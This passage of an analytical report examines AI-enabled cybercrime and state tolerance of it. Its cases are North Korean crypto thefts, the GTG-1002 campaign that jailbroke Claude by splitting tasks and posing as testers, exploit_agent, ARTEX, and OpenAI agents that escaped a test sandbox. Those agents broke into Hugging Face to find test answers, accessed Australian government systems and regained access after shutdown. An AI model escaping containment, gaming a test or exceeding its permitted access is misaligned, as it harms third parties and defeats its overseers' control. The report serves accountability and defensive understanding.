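The city raids fit Ruser's explanation quite well, because the junta can send police into Yangon without provoking a militia. The raids also support his warning that a gang can operate with just a rented building, computers and tolerant police. Many compounds closed, above all in Laukkai, but much of the business moved. It is hard to tell how much the business shrank, because the junta supplies most of the figures and counts buildings and arrests rather than the gangs' income.

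### North Korea's thefts

In February 2016 hackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York payment orders for about $1 billion in the name of Bangladesh's central bank, which kept an account there. Banks stopped most of the transfers, but the hackers still got $81 million. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over the theft.

North Korea's hackers have since moved mainly to cryptocurrency, which a thief with the right digital keys can send without a bank's approval. In February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until 29 October 2026, when about $6.3 billion left the wallets of Binance, the world's largest exchange.

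TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the country's thefts since 2017 at $12.8 billion across 100 incidents. Binance alone accounts for half of that, so the total depends heavily on a few large break-ins. Most of the Binance money was gone in about 20 minutes. North Korea's share of the cryptocurrency stolen by hackers worldwide rose from 7 per cent in 2020 to 85 per cent in 2026.

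TRM Labs and Chainalysis, which both trace cryptocurrency payments, blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within a day. The FBI agreed on 31 October and attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the group it had blamed for the Bybit theft. *What is TraderTraitor?* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that an 11-nation team monitoring sanctions against North Korea traces the group's origins to the country's spy agency. That makes the thefts "state-executed" on Healey's spectrum, well beyond tolerance.

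North Korea denies the FBI's claim. Kim Jong-un's sister called it a "grave political provocation", according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Donald Trump also doubted the claim, telling reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea" on the day the FBI published its finding, according to Yeni Safak's *FBI* (2026). His doubt probably made an American penalty less likely, however sound the FBI's evidence.

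American officials say the money pays for weapons, and a UN panel has linked the stolen cryptocurrency to nuclear weapons development. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue* describes the spending slightly more broadly, as going to weapons "and other priorities". None of these statements traces the proceeds of a particular theft to a particular missile. Such tracing would not matter much, because stolen money that buys food or fuel frees other money for the weapons programme.

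### Why more sanctions deter so little

Like Russia since its invasion of Ukraine, North Korea already faces so many sanctions that another round would add little. Those sanctions, imposed over its nuclear and missile programmes, may even make theft more attractive, because a country that cannot export freely has fewer other ways to earn foreign currency.

Sanctions meant to stop North Korea's weapons programme have evidently not stopped the thefts that help to fund it. But they do make stolen money harder to spend, and North Korea might steal more without them. A threat from China, its main trading partner, would have far more influence than further American sanctions.

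Freezing the money has had a more direct effect. After the Binance theft, the companies that issue dollar-backed coins and other partners froze nearly $2.7 billion, about 42 per cent of the total. On 23 November the American government filed to forfeit part of that sum (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). The thieves still had up to $3.7 billion before laundering costs, more than twice the Bybit haul. TRM Labs found that $2.4 billion of it was in assets such as Ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

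### What AI does for the thieves

North Korea also earns money by placing its citizens in remote IT jobs under false names. In one scheme, two Americans ran "laptop farms", rooms of computers that made the workers appear to be in the United States. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the workers used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 American companies. The scheme brought in just over $5 million, far less than the big thefts, but Fortune (2025) noted that such employees also gain inside access that has led to large breaches.

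These workers use language models to write more convincing CVs and to sound natural in interviews. Other North Korean hackers use AI to choose whom to deceive. One group, UNC2970, used Google's Gemini model to profile potential targets and to look up job roles and salaries at defence and security companies, according to The Hacker News (2026).

In the scheme that the FBI calls FaceStealer, North Korean hackers use a stolen account to invite someone to a video meeting, where the victim sees a recording of a person they know or an AI-made deepfake of a well-known figure in cryptocurrency. The hackers then pretend that the sound has failed and offer a "fix" that installs malware. They stole more than $400 million this way in 18 months, according to FinanzNachrichten's *North Korean Hackers Stole $400 Mln In Crypto Using Fake Video Calls*.

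MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE is Google's name for a suspected North Korean hacking cluster that attacks cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes its methods. Fake recruiters sent targets to bogus meeting sites and got them to run harmful commands. The recruiters' profile photos carried a hidden watermark that identifies AI-made images. Once inside a company, the hackers changed a settings file for Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. When a programmer next opened the assistant, it downloaded a back door. The hackers used the AI tool mainly to gain access, and it followed its altered settings.

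The Binance theft also involved AI tools, though how much they mattered is unclear. In June an engineer trying to install an AI coding assistant downloaded a tampered program, and the attackers learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September they interviewed another engineer for a fake job and got him to download an infected coding test. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' machines, and nine days later they ran the script that emptied the wallets. Binance did not explain what the AI tool was or how the hackers used it, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*.

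In all of these cases, people chose the targets, held the fake interviews and decided when to strike, while AI made particular steps faster or more believable. Speed alone isn't evidence of autonomy, since an ordinary script can empty a wallet in minutes. Security firms also report that the thieves now launder money with new automated methods (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*), but these need not involve an AI that makes its own decisions.

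Much of this evidence comes from AI companies monitoring their own users, and that monitoring may soon reveal less. In *The Offline Turn*, the security blogger cyberwarrior76 reports that the North Korean group Kimsuky has begun running AI models on its own machines, where no supplier can log its requests or ban its account.

The use of AI in Myanmar's compounds is less well documented. The 105-member gang in Yangon still recruited Chinese speakers through Telegram and worked them in 12-hour shifts. A language model that translates messages would let such a gang defraud people whose languages none of its staff speak. If AI also replaced most of the workers, the gang would have fewer captives to guard and could operate without a compound that is visible on satellite images.

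### A weak host and an isolated host

A host state tolerates the crime when B + C > pS + sD. For Myanmar's junta, the largest term is C, the cost of enforcement, which includes the risk that a militia will change sides. In an invented example, the junta's gain (B) is 10, C is 60, the expected penalty (pS) is 30 and the junta's share of the damage (sD) is 5. The left side totals 70 and the right side 35, so the junta does nothing. If outsiders took away its whole gain, the left side would still be 60, and the junta would still do nothing.

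The expected penalty would have to more than double, to over 65, before the junta acted. China's threat in Laukkai eventually became that serious, because the junta stood to lose the city. The alternative is to lower C. Ruser wants foreign governments to work with the opposition and to encourage talks between it and the militias about other ways to make a living. The militias would then have less reason to fight for the compounds. This would be slow work in the middle of a war, and opposition groups can be tempted too, as KK Park's lease shows.

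North Korea has no such enforcement problem, since it can order its hackers to stop. It also pays for their work, so C drops out and an operating cost, K, is subtracted from the gain. The government keeps stealing if B – K is greater than pS + sD. If, again with invented numbers, B is 100, K is 5, the expected penalty is 5 and the damage at home is zero, the government gains 95 from stealing against an expected loss of 5. Doubling the penalty would raise that loss only to 10. Freezing 42 per cent of the haul, as happened after the Binance theft, would still leave a gain of 53 against the original loss of 5. Exchanges and coin issuers would have to stop about 90 per cent of the money before theft ceased to be profitable.

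Either government might similarly protect an AI that earned it money, but only North Korea's could reliably promise to switch the AI off. An offer to lift sanctions would give North Korea a reason to do so, but those sanctions are mainly a response to its nuclear weapons, which it has shown little sign of giving up.

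## Two hacking operations run by AI: GTG-1002 and exploit_agent

North Korea's hackers used AI for particular steps of a theft and did the rest themselves. In two other operations, AI did most of the hacking. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, attributed the first, GTG-1002, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Google found the second, exploit_agent, on a server whose operator nobody has publicly identified. As far as anyone can tell, the AI did what its operators wanted in both cases, so these are cases of human misuse rather than rogue AI. They matter for state tolerance because AI changes the evidence that other governments need before they can penalise a host state.

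### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming assistant. It spent the next ten days investigating, closing accounts and warning the organisations affected. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers, whom the company calls GTG-1002, had targeted about 30 organisations. These included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

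The hackers had built a program that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, none of which looked harmful by itself, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, the hackers also posed as security staff running a legitimate test. After a person typed in a target, Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported what it found. A person then decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected login details and worked out which systems they opened, but a person had to approve their use. A person also decided which data to take.

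Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this figure on the volume and timing of requests, which reached several per second, but did not define a unit of work. In a shorter summary, it estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Measured by time, the human share was even smaller. In one worked example, Claude spent up to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent up to ten minutes reviewing its findings, or 4 per cent of the total if both took the maximum time. Those ten minutes included the decision to attack, however, so the percentage is a poor guide to who was in control.

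Claude also made mistakes. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded at the time as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

As the model's provider, Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions and Claude's answers across many victims at once, whereas investigators normally start from a victim's machines and work backwards. Anthropic could not see what the hackers did with other AI models or on their own computers. It found signs that the hackers had given other teams their access to victims' systems for longer operations, and those teams may never have used Claude.

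Anthropic published a lot about the hackers' methods and almost nothing about their identity. It named no victims, didn't explain why it blamed China, and gave no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other companies could have searched for in their own records. Security researchers complained about these gaps at the time, including Kevin Beaumont, who pointed to the missing indicators. Another researcher, Dan Tentler, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else did. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". China rejected the accusation and said it opposes hacking.

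Withholding such details can be reasonable, since publishing them may show hackers which servers to abandon. But outsiders then have to take the attribution on trust. Even if Anthropic is right, "state-sponsored" could refer to several levels on Healey's spectrum of state responsibility. Government employees may have run the campaign, or a contractor may have run it on government orders or with general encouragement.

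Anthropic could cut the hackers off from Claude without China's help, because it ran the model they depended on. If an operation runs its own models, no provider can cut it off this way.

### A server that turned patches into attacks

When a software company fixes a security flaw, it releases an update, or patch. Hackers can compare the code before and after the patch to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't yet installed the patch. exploit_agent automates this work.

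Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left open to the internet, and described it on 16 November 2026 in a joint report with Mandiant, its incident-response business. The system uses several AI models, some of them leading commercial models and others run locally. It compares versions of popular web applications to look for a flaw, then drafts an attack and launches it without asking a human. According to Help Net Security, the server also held stolen data and scripts for the later stages of a break-in, including some that removed back doors left by rival hackers.

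Google said this was the first time it had seen hackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without human involvement. In September, it had reported not yet seeing anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. One case in that report came fairly close. A suspected thief broke into a company's cloud account and used AI agents to collect thousands of login details in less than six hours. The agents ran the scanning, fixed problems and switched internet addresses by themselves.

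The November finding covers only one stage of a hacking operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to take another three to six months to appear. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many victims there were or establish that an attack written by exploit_agent had led to the stolen data. Although exploit_agent has a narrower job than Claude had in GTG-1002, it runs without the human approval that the GTG-1002 hackers gave for each break-in.

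There is little evidence of who the operator is. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, the comments in a configuration file are in Russian and include an instruction to enter the keys for the AI models "here, not in the chat". That sounds like an AI coding assistant writing for its user, and assistants usually answer in the user's language, so the operator probably reads Russian. But tens of millions of people outside Russia also read Russian, and a hacker who wanted to look Russian could ask a model for Russian comments.

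The victims don't narrow down the operator's location much either. Google's data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A criminal in Russia who avoids Russian victims might choose these sites, but so might a criminal in Belgium or Morocco. Even the server's location would prove little, because people often rent servers in other countries.

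Proof that exploit_agent's operator speaks Russian would not show that the Russian government knows about the operation. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 90 per cent chance that the operator speaks Russian, a 60 per cent chance that a Russian-speaking operator lives in Russia, and a 30 per cent chance that officials there would know what such a person was doing. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 16 per cent. If Google proved beyond doubt that the operator spoke Russian, the figure would rise only to 18 per cent. To show that officials knew, investigators would need other evidence, such as a payment to an official or a complaint that the police had ignored.

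### One tool with many users

Google's report also covered ARTEX, a free program that has spread widely among hackers. A developer using the name Autumn-27 posted it online in July 2026. It is meant for penetration testing, in which companies pay people to attack their systems and find weak points. ARTEX directs several AI agents through such an attack. It has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to an outside one. Hackers mostly choose models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which are capable and cheap and have weak safeguards.

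The FBI warned on 13 November that hackers had been using the ARTEX program since at least August against targets that included banks, governments and hospitals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The alert summarised 11 earlier reports and described no new incidents. The FBI did not name a government behind the attacks or give a total number of victims, as Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* notes.

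The developer had already withdrawn the program on 8 October because of the abuse. That made little difference, since other people had copied it and were distributing their own versions. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet.

The known users of ARTEX have little in common. Microsoft says that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX after compromising a cloud backup service, and tried to get into the accounts of more than 2,250 of the service's customers. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists three others. A second Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, attacked more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. A Chinese-speaking hacker took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean banks. A South Korean gang stole 8.2 million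 records, mostly with ARTEX.

The tool's origin is therefore weak evidence about its user. After the bank thefts, Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, warned against assuming that China was responsible just because investigators had found traces of a Chinese-language tool, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). The gang illustrates his point, because its members were Koreans who used the same tool on Korean victims.

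### How AI changes the clues

Technical attribution usually combines clues such as the hackers' software, servers, accounts, working habits and choice of victims. Several clues that agree can be convincing, even though any one of them can mislead. AI weakens some of these clues more than others.

Software is probably the worst affected. A hacking group that writes its own programs can give itself away when the same unusual code turns up at a new victim. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free tools, and its custom code mainly connected them to Claude. Frameworks such as ARTEX also get AI models to write attack code for a single use, so investigators may not see the same code again. In August 2026 someone attacked Taiwanese government systems using two free agent programs together, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. Taiwan confirmed the attack but did not publicly blame a state, according to Tenable's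 *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found Hermes Agent in another hacker's campaign, so investigators can't identify the Taiwan attackers from its presence.

Investigators can also no longer assume that a government paid for a fast, wide campaign. The size of an operation used to be a clue because only a well-funded team could attack many targets at once. Lim thinks human hackers would have needed weeks or months for the Korean bank attacks, which took days. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes an unsophisticated, Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks in early 2026.

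The whole GTG-1002 case depends on evidence from an AI company's monitoring, which is not available when hackers run models locally. exploit_agent uses local models for at least part of its work, and North Korea's Kimsuky group has begun to use them too. The Israeli news site ynet reports that a Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, installs open models in its victims' cloud accounts, so the victims pay for the computing and AI companies cannot monitor the requests. Investigators can still examine the machines that run the models, but they have to find them first and may need the host state's help.

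Hackers who want the best commercial models can use stolen accounts instead. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* describes underground shops that sell access to AI models and route their customers' requests through a pool of stolen login details. The AI company sees what looks like a legitimate customer, and the billing details lead to the account's owner, who is also a victim. Mandiant has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Charges that large soon attract attention, but by then the hackers may have moved to another account.

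From 3 October to 5 November 2026, Amazon observed a campaign that paid for itself in this way. ARTEX agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet and stole their access keys. They tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which paid for the AI models that searched for more keys, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. People instructed these agents, but a rogue AI could fund itself the same way, and closing one stolen account would not stop it.

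AI also leaves fewer human habits to trace. Analysts have used hackers' sleeping hours, holidays, mistyped commands and favourite tricks to guess a time zone or recognise a team. An AI agent can work through the night and write in any language.

The people who instruct the agents still have habits, though, and the agents keep detailed records of the instructions they receive. Amazon discovered the key-stealing campaign when the agents tried to use decoy servers that it had disguised as AI services. The agents' requests included their working memory, which contained prompts in simplified Chinese and signs of computers set to Chinese time. Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that several groups linked to China were responsible, partly because the targets suited Chinese interests. Unit 42 was able to see another operator's files because an agent accidentally put them on the open internet.

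The Korean bank thief was even more careless. According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, researchers found open folders containing records of the thief's sessions with AI tools. The thief had asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data. In another session, someone supplied personal details and asked for a CV that presented the results of the hacking campaign. The researchers think these details are probably the thief's but can't prove it. They believe the thief speaks Chinese and wanted money, and they have not linked the thefts to any known group.

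Such records are much better evidence than a few comments in a configuration file, since weeks of conversation would be hard to fake. Languages and time settings are easier to fake, and even when real, they indicate a person's background rather than a government's orders.

Amazon also found an instruction to leave mainland Chinese targets and government domains alone. Russian ransomware groups have a similar rule about Russia and friendly countries. Both a criminal who fears the police at home and a spy would give such an order, so the instruction isn't evidence of which one wrote it. But it affects the host state's calculation, because an agent with this instruction starts out sparing victims at home, as the criminals' bargain requires. Nobody knows whether the agent would still follow the instruction once it was out of human control.

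Older kinds of clues still help investigators trace careless hackers. Microsoft found that one internet address linked Storm-0940's attack on the backup service to its earlier campaign of automated password guessing, according to Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026). Microsoft publicly blamed the group on 21 October, six days after the first reports of the backup attack.

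### Speed at the cost of stealth

Google says that current AI frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". Storm-0940's password guessing, for example, produced more than 151,000 failed logins against 327 accounts in five days, peaking at 2,900 a minute. That many failed logins are hard to miss, but the group sometimes went from its first attempt to privileged access in less than three hours, so a victim could notice the attack too late to stop it.

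Noise also helps victims more than it helps investigators identify the attacker. The traces that Google describes can show that an attacker is using ARTEX, but not which group it is, because so many groups use it.

Amazon saw the same mixture of speed and clumsiness in Cairn, another free framework, after finding a Cairn server open to the internet. For about 48 hours from 8 September 2026, its agents attacked universities in East Asia outside mainland China. They found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program in about 11 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*. They also attacked one database for about 16 hours and tried more than 30,000 login combinations on another machine, both without success. A human spy worried about being noticed would probably have given up sooner.

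Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies covert operations, argues that AI favours defence because covert work depends on deception. A spy has to get into a system and stay there unnoticed. His earlier paper *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) argues that hackers who gain speed, stronger effects or more control usually lose some of the other two. Hurrying leaves less time to study a target and makes mistakes more likely. On this view, a faster attacker is easier to catch, while defenders can use AI's speed without having to hide.

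The cases from 2025 and 2026 give this argument some support. Claude reported false findings to GTG-1002's operators, and ARTEX agents sent their own memory to Amazon. In the GTG-1002 case, people deceived Claude by persuading it that the attack was a legitimate test.

But AI can already help deceive people, as North Korea's fake video calls show, and Google expects the hacking frameworks to become stealthier as the models improve. The noise is also partly the attackers' choice. Hackers who don't mind failing at most of their targets have little reason to slow down, but a more patient operator could use the same tools more carefully.

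Maschmeyer's argument also matters less when the attacker doesn't need to stay hidden. A spy reading a ministry's email for years has to avoid detection the whole time, but a thief may need only a few hours, and a ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands a ransom. If the gang's own government won't arrest its members, the gang loses little when investigators identify them. So AI's lack of stealth is probably a bigger handicap for spies than for criminals whom states tolerate.

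The South Korean gang had no such protection, and police in Seoul did not need another government's permission to arrest its members. Its ringleader began using AI heavily in August 2026, which greatly expanded the hacking, but the gang still recruited people to phone and text employees of the organisations it had robbed and pressure them to pay. Police had opened the case in June after one victim complained. By 15 October they had arrested all seven suspects, with some help from an AI system that sorted the evidence, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*.

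## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face and Australian government sites

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Australian government websites and then the AI hub Hugging Face while OpenAI was training and testing them internally. Unlike the South Korean gang, OpenAI did not want its models to break into other people's systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days but could not identify the intruder. The Australian government did not notice the break-in until OpenAI wrote to it nearly three months later.

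### An attacker that nobody recognised

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A system of AI agents had run the attack from start to finish, but the company did not know which model powered the agents or who was behind them. It had already removed the attacker from its systems, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the safety filters blocked the requests because they contained attack code. The staff used an open model on their own machines instead.

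According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. A day later they found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The two companies were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

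OpenAI (2026) admitted its role on 21 July and said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI's alert. Without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect the activity on its network to the break-in.

The agents had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a software service that linked their closed test environment to the outside. They first reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July to find answers to the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cites Hugging Face's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems,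 so the count probably includes earlier preparations outside them.

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to part of the infrastructure, so they could probably have done far more damage.

### What the models reached in Australia

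The Hugging Face break-in prompted OpenAI to review older training and test runs. In mid-August it found that its models had accessed the websites of four Australian government bodies in June. The most serious case involved Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked a model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, according to the company statement that IT-Online reproduces. It discovered a way into non-public parts of Medicare's statistics service and searched internal files and source code there for the answer.

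OpenAI's statement covers all four bodies.

| Australian body | What the models obtained or did | What they did not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | Individual patient or client records |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Retrieved software settings, operational logs and website metadata through a public crime-mapping tool | Crime records of individuals |
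| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve report settings and aggregate survey statistics | Individual medical records or identifiable survey responses |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved aggregate statistics that appear to have been public; failed in attempts to bypass access controls | Individual medical records |

Only the Services Australia case is clearly a break-in. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian information was meant to be public. It initially considered the Institute's case not serious enough to disclose because the activity looked like ordinary public access, Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, according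 to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

These descriptions come from OpenAI, which has changed one of them. In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords and keys). The later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

Accounts also disagree about when the Medicare intrusion happened. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated it to 18 July, which is a month too late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, and puts it at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's email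 arrived on 10 September, Australian time, 84 days after the American date of the intrusion and 83 days after the Australian one.

For much of that time OpenAI did not know about the intrusion. But its security team had documented it by 12 August and took another 29 days to email Services Australia, using a mailbox where members of the public can report security flaws. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, when the company's security team already knew about the intrusion.

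OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and that it should have told Australia much sooner. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email. The company has since become faster, telling the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours the week before the hearing, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

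### Why OpenAI could stop its models

In both incidents the models were out-of-bounds agents, which OpenAI could still turn off. They seem to have pursued the tasks OpenAI had given them, but in ways it had not allowed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Nobody could stop the agents permanently without knowing whose they were. Until 20 July, Hugging Face could defend its own systems but didn't know whom to contact. After that, it was dealing with OpenAI, which wanted to help.

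OpenAI's control of the compute mattered even more. The agents stored files and relayed traffic through outside services, but the models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. On 20 July OpenAI halted the ExploitGym runs and cut off most of the research environment's network access. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the main research model and closely related models. On 29 July they found one more version still running with little traffic and shut it down. OpenAI had needed nine days to find every copy even with full authority over its own machines, and outsiders facing an unhelpful host state would presumably need much longer.

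Turning off a model doesn't remove what it leaves behind, either. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found key material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's network. OpenAI had to rebuild the compromised systems as well as stop the models to prevent a repeat.

The US government also helped, mostly by not interfering. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and the United States is an ally of Australia. OpenAI was free to warn the Australian government, share technical evidence and send an executive to Sydney. A hostile government might have forbidden all of that, or kept such a capable model for its own spies. OpenAI shut its models down voluntarily, so nobody found out what the US government would have done if the company had refused.

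### What the word "rogue" leaves out

News reports about both incidents said that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. Critics object that this blames the software for decisions that people made. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The blogger Simon Willison (2026) called it an "accidental cyberattack", which implies that someone caused it unintentionally.

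OpenAI's own timeline supports the critics. In May agents began using an internal software service to leave messages for each other, and some used it to get onto the internet without permission. An internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The service crashed on 4 July. Staff found that someone had taken control of it, took it offline, blocked the weak points they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages at the time.

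OpenAI's choices had also shaped how the models behaved. It ran the test with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full capabilities, and it had trained the main research model to be highly persistent. OpenAI's training may also have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Smalley and Greig's publication that he saw a very traditional lesson in the incidents, which was not to rely on the thing you are trying to contain to contain itself.

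OpenAI had also been slow to tell the public about an incident earlier in 2026. A swarm of its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, and the company kept quiet about it for weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

Still, "rogue" fits in a way that "accident" does not, because nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or planned the steps that led there. OpenAI had blocked the weak points it found in early July, but the agents escaped through one that nobody knew about. By then some kind of escape was foreseeable, but this particular attack was much less so.

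Describing an AI agent as "rogue" can affect how governments respond. Its host state can then treat the attack as nobody's fault and do nothing. A less friendly state could say the same about an attack it had ordered, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

### Australia looks for a crime

Albanese called the Medicare intrusion unacceptable and said his government was considering "possible law-enforcement and legislative responses", according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) that the inquiry he announced would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said "we would prosecute humans who did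 such hacking."

No charges followed. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This reason is strange because the victim was a government agency and the prime minister had publicly discussed the intrusion. Hugging Face, a private company, had gone to law enforcement within days.

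On 10 November reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. He did not answer directly and described the direct effects of the intrusion as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Head Topics states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question.

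Intent is probably the main obstacle to prosecution. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusion. But nobody at OpenAI told the model to break in, and a model can't stand trial. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, seemed to have this gap in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

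The government turned to new legislation instead. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned and plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers who do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. These measures concern future incidents, so Australia will probably not punish OpenAI for what happened in June.

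Australia also had reasons to be lenient with the company. Its government is keen to attract investment from American AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. When the news broke, OpenAI and Anthropic were partners in planned data centres that would be among the country's biggest. The data centres still needed government clearance, though, which gave Canberra some leverage.

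The Australian government also had to consider how the United States would react. The Trump administration already resented Australia's social media ban for under-16s, and American officials had attacked as "censorship" a plan to make technology companies responsible for their users' safety. Henry Fraser, who researches technology law at Queensland University of Technology, thought the government either expected no American backlash or had decided that voters' worries about AI mattered more.

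### Washington stays quiet and California sues

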